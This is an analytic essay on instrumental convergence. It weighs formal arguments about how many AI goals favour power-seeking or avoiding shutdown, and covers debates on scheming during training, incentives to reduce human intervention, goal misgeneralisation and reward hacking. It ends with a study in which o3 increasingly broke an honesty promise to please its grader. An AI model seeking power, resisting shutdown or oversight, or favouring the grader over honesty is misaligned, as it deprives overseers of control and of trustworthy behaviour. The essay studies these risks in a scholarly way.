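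$$P(\text{seek})=P(u_0<pM)=p\,\mathbb{E}[M]=\frac{pk}{k+1}$$

With nine other prizes and certain success, the agent seeks the capability 90 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is a half, the figure falls to 45 per cent. Adding more prizes raises this figure only slightly, because the probability that the agent seeks the capability can never exceed its chance of success.

If the agent were simply given the capability and kept the known prize as an option, the capability would still help with 90 per cent of goals. But fewer than half of agents would try to get it if they had even odds of success.

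The share also depends on how easy the agents are to please. In the table, the hard-to-please agents give one of the ten prizes a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and the easy-to-please agents give one prize 0 and the rest 1.

| Chance of success | Hard to please | Uniform utilities | Easy to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% seek | 81% seek | 10% seek |
| 0.5 | 90% seek | 45% seek | 10% seek |
| 0.1 | 90% seek | 9% seek | 10% seek |

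A hard-to-please agent has nothing to lose unless the known prize is the one it wants, so it will take even a poor chance at the others. An easy-to-please agent is nearly always content with the known prize. All three distributions treat the ten prizes symmetrically, so we can infer very little from symmetry alone about how many agents will give up a known prize for a capability.

Tarsney leaves such calculations to later work. He thinks the exact figures hardly matter for deciding whether to worry, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough. He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and lose a lot by failing. Answering that requires a well-supported distribution of goals, which he does not claim to have.

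### Near-absolute power

Prediction becomes easier if the agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Agents may disagree about whether removal is better than promotion, but absolute power lets an agent do both, and no situation offers any agent a higher expected utility. It therefore matters much less that the rankings are incomplete. Certainty about every outcome is probably impossible in practice, but having slightly less control lowers an agent's expected utility only slightly.

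How much an agent will risk to gain power depends on what it expects without it. Suppose power would give an agent a 99 per cent chance of its favourite outcome, worth 1, and that failure is worth 0. An agent that now expects a utility of 0.05 will try to gain power if its chance of success is above about 5 per cent. One that now expects 0.95 will try only if its chance is above about 96 per cent. To predict what these agents will do, we need to know how much utility they already expect, but we don't need to know their goals.

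Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in replies to critics, suggest that AI systems might face hostile conditions, where people constantly destroy and replace them and frustrate most of their goals. Such systems would resemble the agent that expects 0.05. Tarsney contrasts the prospect of absolute power with a world much like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't come close to it. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and may rule out things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. He thinks convergence would then be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

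An agent can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's power. In another of Tarsney's examples, a group of friends orders a pizza, and all of them are so meek that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each friend has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power limits the others', but Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

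Thorstad observes that most people don't seek total control over humanity, partly because they expect to fail, but also because they find the prospect unappealing. This second reason is hard to express in Tarsney's model, because if only the final outcome matters, an agent with absolute power can still choose the quiet life it wanted. An agent can find power unappealing only if it also cares whether it holds power or how it gained it.

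### What Gallow and Tarsney count as an outcome

Gallow's agents can care about such things, and this explains most of the apparent conflict between the two philosophers. Tarsney finds a gain that random agents choose with probability 1, whereas no act can be chosen with probability 1 in Gallow's grand-world decisions. Both are right, because no grand world can result from two different acts. An act that brings a gain therefore can't offer all the lotteries that were available without it, and neither inclusion nor interiority ever holds between two acts.

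The ability to move one percentage point between A, B and C shows how much this matters. If an agent cares only about which of these outcomes occurs, it takes the ability with probability 1. If "A with the ability" and "A without it" count as different outcomes, and likewise for B and C, there are six outcomes instead of three. When their utilities are independent and uniform, the agent takes the ability only about 51 per cent of the time. The gain from the ability is no smaller than before, but the random differences in utility between the outcomes with the ability and those without it nearly always outweigh that gain.

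Permuted inclusion can still hold between acts in a grand world. In Take or Wait, the four prizes an agent can get by waiting include a relabelled copy of the one it can take now. Tarsney's theorem about permuted inclusion then implies that a random agent is at least as likely to wait as to take the prize, which agrees with Gallow's result.

Real agents may fall somewhere between these two models. Suppose an agent's best and worst outcomes are 1 apart in utility, and it also attaches some value to having the ability itself, equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. The one-point ability adds 0.01, so the 55 per cent of such agents that value having it at more than −0.01 would take it. If the ability could move 20 percentage points instead, it would add 0.2, and even the agents most averse to having it would take it. Tarsney accepts that no goal could be absolutely convergent if agents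 might have arbitrarily strong aversions to particular acts. He still expects weak and strict convergence to hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it.

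## Which measure over goals, and what the goals are about

Anyone who claims that capability gains serve most goals has to decide first what goals assign value to, and then how to weigh goals against one another. The first decision alone can determine whether the claim holds. Gallow and Tarsney made these decisions in different ways.

### States, sights and commands

Take the robot that can shut down or go on to a workshop or a library. On the first day it can turn itself off or stay on. On the second day it sends its wheels a command, left or right. Suppose that turning itself off cuts the power to its wheels and camera, but not to the circuit that issues commands. There are then four things it can do:

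| First day | Second day | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Left | Where it started |
| Off | Right | Where it started |
| On | Left | Workshop |
| On | Right | Library |

If goals assign values to the three places, staying on is best for two-thirds of goals by permutation symmetry, as before. If goals instead assign values to the four sequences of commands, each sequence is equally likely to have the highest value. Two of the four begin with turning off, so staying on is best for exactly half of goals, and goals no longer converge on it.

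Now let the second day's choice repeat for nine days. The robot's goal might concern only its final place, or everything its camera records, or every command it issues:

| What the goal assigns values to | Possibilities after turning off | Possibilities after staying on | Share of goals for which staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final place | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Everything the camera records | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
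| Every command issued | 512 | 512 | 50% |

So goals about histories can make convergence much stronger or remove it completely. Convergence disappears in the last row because every first choice leads to equally many histories. We can pair each history that begins with turning off with the one that begins with staying on and continues the same way. Swapping the values within each pair turns any goal that favours turning off into an equally likely goal that favours staying on. Gallow's grand worlds also include the agent's choices, but Take or Wait still favoured waiting because taking a prize ended the game, leaving no further choices.

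The same reasoning applies to capability gains. Suppose the robot can spend the first day either idling or installing an upgrade. If the upgrade doubles its speed, it can issue 512 sequences of commands either way, and the upgrade is best for only half of the goals about commands. If the upgrade adds a third command, there are 19,683 sequences after upgrading and 512 after idling, so the upgrade is best for about 97 per cent of these goals. An agent that values its own movements benefits from having more movements to choose from, but has no general reason to want movements that achieve more. Most of what Bostrom means by better technology helps an agent achieve more with its movements.

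### Any behaviour maximises something

The usual arguments for expected utility theory don't exclude goals like the one in the last row, even though nobody would deliberately build a machine that cares about commands sent to dead wheels. According to these arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences or beliefs will do badly by its own standards, like the one that lost money to the bookie in Bostrom's example. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that they exclude no behaviour if utility can depend on whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. The ticket buyer may just like histories in which it buys both tickets. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories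 full of twitching and 0 to the rest.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between consistency and pursuing goals in the everyday sense. Such a connection needs a premise beyond consistency, and an obvious one is that people build machines to get results and discard those that go round in circles. That is a good reason to expect useful machines to care about results, but it is a fact about engineering and doesn't follow from expected utility theory.

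The thesis therefore needs to restrict what goals are about, so that "almost any final goal" means something like "almost any final goal that concerns results". The orthogonality thesis can't justify this restriction, because it allows an intelligent agent to care about its own movements as readily as about paperclips. Many human goals also concern both a result and the history that led to it, such as the goal of winning an election honestly.

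### Where uniform measures fail

Suppose we accept the restriction to results. The natural next step is to treat all the remaining goals alike, but mathematics often prevents this.

Suppose the possible goals are to make exactly one paperclip, exactly two, exactly three and so on without end. No probability distribution gives them all the same probability, because probabilities must add up to 1, and infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise. We could consider only the goals up to some limit, but then the answer depends on the limit. Suppose an agent can make up to a million paperclips and an upgrade would let it make up to a billion. The upgrade helps with 99.9 per cent of the goals up to a billion paperclips, but with only about 0.1 per cent of the goals up to a trillion, because most of those require more paperclips than even the upgraded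 agent could make.

The volume measure has a similar problem. It works for any finite number of outcomes, which is all that Tarsney allows. With infinitely many outcomes, the cube of possible goals has infinitely many dimensions, and there is no standard notion of volume for such a space. A ball in the space contains infinitely many separate smaller balls of equal size. If the small balls all have the same positive volume, the large one has infinite volume. If they all have zero volume, then in the usual spaces of this kind, so does everything else.

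Suppose the outcomes are all the possible temperatures of a room. We can still draw a separate random number for each outcome, but the utility of 20 degrees is then unrelated to the utility of 20.001 degrees, and the resulting function varies so erratically that its average over a range of temperatures is generally undefined. An agent with such a goal would have no expected utilities to maximise. Mathematicians can define random functions that vary smoothly, but we would have to choose how smoothly they vary.

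A defender can answer that a finite list of outcomes is enough, because a finite machine can distinguish only finitely many. We then have to decide how to divide the world into outcomes. Suppose the robot can turn itself off with its arm up or down, and we count these as two outcomes. There are now four end states instead of three, and staying on is best for only half of goals instead of two-thirds. Dreamland relied on the same weakness on a larger scale.

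If the robot doesn't care about its arm, its goal assigns the same utility to both "off" states. Goals with two equal utilities have zero volume in the four-outcome cube, so the only goals the coarser description can express are negligible under the finer one.

Tarsney's strongest result is less vulnerable to this problem. Suppose an ability lets an agent shift one percentage point of probability between A, B and C, and we then split A into two versions, with a 50% chance of each whenever A occurs. The ability is worthless only if B and C have the same utility and the utilities of the two versions of A average to that value. Such goals still have zero volume, so the ability helps almost all goals in the strict sense. The result fails if the finer description also includes whether the agent has the ability, as Gallow's grand worlds do.

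### Bertrand's paradox

All these attempts rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The classic case against it is the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about circles.

A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. If an equilateral triangle has its corners on the circle, how likely is a random chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, goes through three answers. We could pick the chord's two ends at random on the circle. If we turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner, the chord is longer than a side when the other end falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3. We could instead pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord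 through it at a right angle to the radius. The chord is longer when the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2. Or we could pick the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle. The chord is longer when the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with the same centre, half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each of the three methods gives equal weight to a different set of possibilities. The essay concludes that "random" has no meaning until we know something about the process that picks the chord.

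Capability gains can raise the same difficulty. Suppose every goal is to build a square plaza of some exact size, up to a kilometre on each side. An agent can already build plazas up to 500 metres on each side, and an upgrade would let it build the rest. The upgrade serves half of these goals if all side lengths are equally likely, but three-quarters if all areas are equally likely, because a 500-metre plaza has a quarter of the maximum area.

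Some philosophers try to rescue the principle of indifference by restricting it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses Michael Huemer's proposal to apply it only to the more fundamental of two quantities, the one that explains the other. If the people who set the goals choose a length and the area follows from it, we should treat all lengths as equally likely. This rule is sensible, but to use it we have to know how the goals come about, and we were supposed to be able to apply the principle without knowing that.

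### Four ways to weigh goals

Permutation symmetry is a weaker assumption than a uniform distribution, since it allows most agents to be easy to please or most to be hard to please. The majorities that Turner and Tadepalli prove hold in both cases. But it also requires every outcome on the list to be interchangeable with every other. Suppose an agent loves a world with a million paperclips and loves a world with a million and one almost as much. If we swap the value of the second world with that of an empty desert, the resulting goal must be just as likely as the original.

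Gallow assumes that the values of different worlds are independent, which makes nearly all goals impossible to summarise. Suppose a goal only marks each of 1,000 worlds as good or bad. The full list of marks takes 1,000 bits (0s or 1s). Fewer than one in a thousand such goals has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list, because there are too few shorter descriptions. Goals that a person could state in a sentence are therefore a tiny minority. On this assumption, Bostrom's examples would be a very poor guide to "almost any goal", but most people who make the claim surely have in mind goals more like his examples.

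Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, restricts the thesis to goals that someone could specify compactly. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces the idea with a traveller who finds giant pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller doesn't know what the structure is for, but can guess that intelligent beings built it, because an efficient way to move energy would serve a great many compactly specifiable goals.

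The semi-formal version considers every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language, and keeps those that work as utility functions an agent could realistically compute and plan with. A strategy is convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of these functions, it seems that the best plan an agent could find would involve it. The article calls the 90 per cent threshold arbitrary and relies on intuition to judge whether a strategy meets it, so it defines convergence without proving that any strategy is convergent. It also claims convergence only for the "vast majority" of goals. One exception is an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors.

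Counting programs equally can favour simple goals even though most programs are long, because a long program can express a simple goal. Suppose the language ignores everything after a mark that ends the program. Among 1,000-bit programs, a goal that takes 100 bits to state appears with every possible filling of the remaining 900 bits. One that takes 120 bits leaves only 880 to fill, so it appears about a million times less often. In such a language, counting programs equally amounts to weighting goals by simplicity, and each additional bit halves a goal's weight.

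This offers a way to compare the goals that people construct by adding clauses. "Make paperclips, but never become more intelligent" takes more bits than "make paperclips", so it has less weight. But "make as many paperclips as possible" may also take more bits than "make a paperclip", and its extra clause gives the agent an unending use for intelligence. Which kind of addition takes fewer bits depends on the language used to describe the goals.

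How much the language matters is partly known. A general-purpose language can run a translator for any other, so switching languages lengthens the shortest statement of a goal by at most the length of the translator. That sounds reassuring, but even a translator of only 100 bits allows a goal's weight to change by a factor of up to

$$2^{100}\approx 10^{30}$$

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers the same problem for a prediction method that gives simpler hypotheses higher starting probabilities. One response is that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate. This helps much less with the claim about almost any goal, because that claim is supposed to hold for agents nobody has observed yet. A defender can say that only a perverse language would give "never upgrade" a one-bit name. That seems fair, and the choice among most ordinary languages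 may make only a modest difference, but the reply depends on a judgement about which languages are reasonable.

Giving simpler goals more weight doesn't restore convergence for goals about commands either. "Always send left" is a very simple goal, probably simpler than any goal that requires describing a workshop.

The fourth candidate is the distribution of goals that a real process produces, such as natural selection, engineering or the training of neural networks. It needs no principle of indifference, since the probabilities are facts about the process. But it can have any shape. Extra speed serves every machine a factory makes if they all have the goal of calculating pi for as long as they can, but it serves none of them if their goal is to have the first thousand digits and they already do.

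These measures support different versions of the thesis:

| Measure | Goals about results | Goals about every command, with equally many histories after each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation symmetry | "Most" when a gain adds enough copies of the existing options; "almost all" when it leaves room in every direction and complete indifference has probability zero | Neither |
| Independent values with a common distribution | The same, if the description of results leaves out the gain itself | Neither |
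| Simplicity | Plausibly "most", but nobody has proved it; never "almost all" in the strict sense if any goal on the list is an exception | Depends on the language |
| A real process | Any answer | Any answer |

Under simplicity weighting, every goal that has a program has a probability above zero, so a single exception is enough to refute the strict claim. Complete indifference is one exception, and it carries a good deal of weight because one of the shortest programs returns the same number whatever happens. If we exclude indifference, the goal of never becoming more intelligent is still an exception.

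### Can counting goals predict what training produces?

Belrose and Pope reject counting goals as a way to predict how AI systems will turn out. They mainly criticize an argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith defines a schemer as a system that behaves well during training because this will help it gain power later. According to the argument, a very wide variety of goals could lead a system to scheme, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith warns that such arguments can go wrong by neglecting how strongly training selects against some kinds of system.

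Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A neural network overfits when it matches its training examples but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, because an overfitting network can do almost anything on new examples. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions from problems to answers is

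$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$$

The network learned to answer new problems from a training set of only 992, even though almost none of the functions that answer those 992 correctly get even half of the other problems right. The share that do is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples and obtained some that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other data. Ordinary training passed close to networks like these but ended at a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new examples.

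Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference. Dice obey the principle only because people make them that way. If every orientation in space were equally likely, a die would often come to rest on a corner. They argue that without this principle there is very little reason to expect scheming, and put its probability at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

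Several critics replied in the discussion below the essay that the parody works only against a bad measure. A neural network can implement a simple function with more settings of its internal numbers than a complicated one. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise. One critic called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a short specification leaves more bits free, as Yudkowsky's list of programs illustrates.

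Another commenter asked what the counting then adds to the argument. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60 per cent, because some guesses are much more probable than others. The critic answered that everybody needs some measure, and that most goals differ from human values under every reasonable one. This would be a strong claim if somebody could show it. A similar reply to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* was that friendly goals are rare in almost any space of goals one could choose. Its author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments".

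The author also offers an analogy from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up one that reliably produces friendly machines. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how people actually train these systems.

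Another reply is that the comparison with overfitting is weak. Testing a network on new examples can show that it has overfitted, but a competent schemer would get those right too. A system with almost any goal could do well in training by playing along, so good results wouldn't reveal which goal it had. This does make scheming harder to rule out by testing, but the reply assumes that almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to play along, which is itself a claim of instrumental convergence. A robot that cares only about its own commands might have no such reason.

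Belrose and Pope seem right that we can learn very little about what training produces from a uniform count of goals. But their argument doesn't refute the theorems, which concern what would serve various goals, not how often training instils each one. The claim that an upgrade serves 90 per cent of goals may be true under the measure it uses, but it doesn't imply that nine in ten trained systems will want the upgrade.

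They raise a further difficulty in counting goals. On the view they favour, an AI system has no underlying goal apart from its behaviour, and talk of goals is a way to classify patterns in what it does. They discuss Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies in a place where nearly all small black dots are flies. A frog that aims at flies behaves there like one that aims at black dots. These may be two names for one goal if goals only describe behaviour in such surroundings, but they are two goals if the frog has a definite aim in its head. A measure over goals has to count them as one or two, so it depends on which view of goals is correct.

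### Doing without a measure

A claim that holds for every goal of a certain kind needs no measure, because it doesn't depend on how much weight each goal has. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid Gallow's objections in this way, with an argument about people's power to override an AI system by switching it off or changing its goal.

Suppose an agent's goal takes time and requires the agent to keep running with the same goal. Let $X^*$ be how much of the goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, $v$ the probability that somebody does, and $L$ the average loss if that happens. The agent can then expect to achieve

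$$X^*-vL$$

If $L$ is above zero, a higher probability of intervention always lowers the amount the agent can expect to get. For example, if an agent expects to make 100 paperclips without an intervention, a 2 per cent chance of one that would lose it 50 lowers its expected total to 99. The same calculation applies to statues or digits of pi. Clark therefore says that the direction of the effect doesn't depend on a distribution over goals, so objections to Gallow's or anyone else's choice of distribution don't apply.

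The conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. The goal must not require human beings to exist and flourish. The agent must also be "settled", meaning that it sees no benefit in being corrected. If the paperclip agent expects its overseers to catch mistakes that would otherwise lose it two paperclips, oversight leaves it better off by one, and the conclusion reverses. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be may also welcome intervention as a chance to learn. The argument excludes goals that an agent can achieve at once, and goals it can leave to others or to a process that no longer needs it. The comparison also holds fixed everything people supply to the agent, including the equipment it runs on.

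Clark admits that with these conditions attached the claim is "nearly analytic", or close to true by definition. The argument shows that an agent has an incentive to reduce the chance of intervention, but not how strong that incentive is. Hardware failure also threatens every goal that takes time, and for a well-behaved agent the chance of intervention may be so close to zero that reducing it further isn't worth any effort. Clark accepts that we can't predict what an agent will do without knowing how strong the incentive is.

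The approach avoids the dispute about random goals, but only by giving up the word "most". Someone could similarly claim that a capability gain helps every agent with room to better achieve its goal, provided that the gain lets it do so and has no drawbacks. This claim is true of every goal it covers and needs no measure, but it doesn't establish how many goals it covers. It excludes the thousand-digit pi machine and the agent that never wants to become more intelligent. We would have to choose a measure to say whether such goals are rare.

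## The goals that training produces

Engineers rarely write an AI system's final goal into its program. In reinforcement learning (RL), they let the system act, score the results, and adjust its internal numbers so that it does more of whatever scored well. The scores shape what the system does in training, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. A shop assistant who never steals may be honest, or may only be afraid of being caught on camera. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that training leaves AI systems' motivations more "underspecified" than their actions.

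Training gives every possible goal a probability, which is the share of runs that would end with that goal if engineers repeated training many times from different random starting points. These probabilities are very hard to observe, because nobody can reliably identify a network's goal from its internal numbers, and large training runs are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Researchers have instead reasoned about which goals would fit the training, or tried to infer a system's goals from its behaviour.

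### Goals that fit the training rewards

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns some goal, represented by a reward function, which may differ from the reward function the engineers used. The goals that training leaves open form the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are the best ones in all the states it visited during training.

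In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. The coin is always at the end of the level in training, so the reward functions consistent with training include some that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its feedback in training was correct.

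Whether a goal fits the training doesn't depend on the rewards it assigns to states the agent never visited, so we can rearrange those rewards in any way and the new goal will fit just as well. Krakovna and Kramar use this to apply Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about rearranged goals to trained agents.

They imagine an agent that arrives somewhere unfamiliar, where one action shuts it down for certain and the others lead to more unfamiliar places. Take a goal for which shutdown is best, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some place the agent can keep returning to. Staying on is now better, provided that the agent cares enough about later rewards. The exact condition is that the expected number of visits to the place $s$, with later visits discounted, is above 1:

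$$V_s=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s)\right]>1$$

$\mathbb{1}(s_t=s)$ is 1 if the agent is at $s$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If $n$ places meet the condition, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different rearrangements that favour staying on, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in the set. In an unfamiliar building where nine rooms meet the condition, that is at least 90 per cent. As the discount factor approaches 1, more places meet the condition and this minimum share rises.

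Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that each goal in the set is equally likely to be the one it learns. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the discount factor is high. The last assumption is that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

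The assumption about negative rewards looks technical, but it matters a great deal. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent that has shut down stays in the shutdown state and keeps collecting whatever reward that state has. Here, it collects the reward only once. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the nine rooms are each one step away. An agent that settles in a room collects the equivalent of ten single rewards, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. If the rewards are independent and uniform, the share of goals for which shutdown is best is:

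| Range of rewards | Shutdown reward repeats | Shutdown reward comes once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% | One in ten billion |
| −1 to 0 | 10% | About 65% |

When rewards are positive, shutting down gives up an endless stream of them, so it serves almost no goal. But when rewards are negative, as for a robot that loses a point for every second it uses electricity, shutting down prevents endless losses. A large part of the agent's reluctance to shut down can therefore come from the decision to give positive rewards for existing and end them at shutdown.

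The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is harder to defend. It brings back a uniform measure for all the situations that training didn't cover, and CoinRun gives us reason to doubt it. In new arrangements of the level, the agent still ran to the end, as it had in training, because the new levels had ends too. Its attitude to the new levels wasn't arbitrary. If a goal attaches value to features that old and new situations share, the rewards for the new situations follow from the rewards for the old ones, so we can't rearrange the new rewards freely.

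The same reservation applies to capability gains. An upgrade that opens up many new places to settle would serve most goals in the set, by the same kind of swap, if agents could value those places in any way at all. Whether it serves most of the goals agents actually learn depends on which features those goals are about.

### Means that become ends

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training pipelines, and tested them in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. They found that salient features, the ones that stand out, drive how an agent's goals carry over to new environments. For agents like these, looking at which features stood out in training should therefore predict their goals better than counting the goals that fit the training.

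Thorstad describes two other cases. One agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then caused deforestation in new environments. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when it was put somewhere with lots of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The key collector is particularly relevant to instrumental convergence because keys were useful only for opening chests, and training seems to have made collecting them a goal in itself. An observer who knew about the chests might mistake the hoarding for a sensible precaution by an agent with a long-term plan, but such an agent would stop once it had enough keys.

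The same thing could happen with more general means, such as information or computing power. If these helped in nearly every training task, a system might come to want them for their own sake. It would then pursue them more persistently than Bostrom's argument predicts, even where they did nothing for its other goals. If many trained systems sought capability for this reason, their behavior would be evidence about the training tasks, not about how many possible final goals capability serves.

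### Understanding morality and acting on it

Thorstad doubts that misgeneralisation will go nearly this wrong in systems trained on vast amounts of human text. He accepts that some misalignment is likely. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but it would not be dangerous. The argument for catastrophe requires much worse misalignment, such as an agent that cares far too little about people losing control of their future, or one that cares so much about some other goal that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss.

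The second possibility, which he calls "rapid swamping", depends partly on how capable the agent is. Suppose an agent values each paperclip at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000,000. If taking over would let it make only a thousand extra paperclips, it would prefer not to. If better technology would let it make ten million, it would prefer to take over, even though its goal hasn't changed. Its behavior while it is weak may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do later.

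People who expect severe misalignment often point to reward misspecification, in which engineers reward a stand-in for what they want. In one case that Thorstad cites, an agent that earned rewards for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In another, engineers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system turned the red brick on end and let it fall. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials.

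Thorstad replies that such failures are easy to understand if engineers must reduce their wishes to a simple formula, but that language models already grasp much more than the formula. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, saying that its aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. It also rejected collecting keys and leaving the chests shut. Thorstad adds that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to what the argument for catastrophe needs, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

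GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it knows what people would want, but weaker evidence about what would motivate it to act. A system can learn from human text what honesty requires and then learn from RL that dishonesty scores better. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* warns that the character a model acquires when it learns to follow instructions may not survive RL. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, including one where the model could tamper with its own reward and one where it evaluated itself. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

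Experimental evidence also supports Thorstad's side. OpenAI trained a model on realistic situations that tested beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, under pressure or competing incentives. This material made up only a small part of the training data, but the model became more truthful, more transparent and more open to correction. It also did better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice. So good conduct, like bad conduct, can spread beyond the situations used in training.

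These results show that moral learning affects behaviour and that the pressure to score well can work against it, which makes either extreme hard to accept. But much of the convergence thesis would still hold even if moral training succeeded completely. A system that sincerely wanted to help patients, for example, would still benefit from better medical knowledge and sharper reasoning.

### Reward as a goal

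Training might also produce a system whose goal is the score itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from the older problem of reward hacking. A reward hack is an action that earns a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The usual example is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect points, although the agent steering it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeker chooses its actions by reasoning about what will earn a high reward, and this may make it behave well. If it sees a way to cheat on a programming test but expects the grader to notice, it writes honest code.

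This makes reward-seeking hard to detect. As long as the grader (the process that scores the model's outputs) rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims behave the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing models' beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

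They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between how often the two copies produce the feature:

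$$R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the rate at which a copy produces $f$, $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, and $\neg f$ is the opposite of $f$. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also express the difference in log-odds, to compare rates near 0 or 100 per cent with rates in the middle. Increases from 90 to 99 per cent and from 50 to 59 per cent are both nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by less than 1.5.

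The design rules out several easier explanations. The documents describe what each party prefers and never how an AI model behaves, so a model can't just copy what it reads about models. Højmark and colleagues kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim there or recognise it as a test. They used two opposed parties because early versions with one party failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain programming style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. To check the method, they trained models to please a known party and confirmed that it identified that party on short programming tasks.

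Most of the features were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that trained only for capability, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, developers or an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little across the run when the conflict was between two of the others.

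They also used a test with moral content, in which the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete its task only by breaking the promise. The two copies broke it at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

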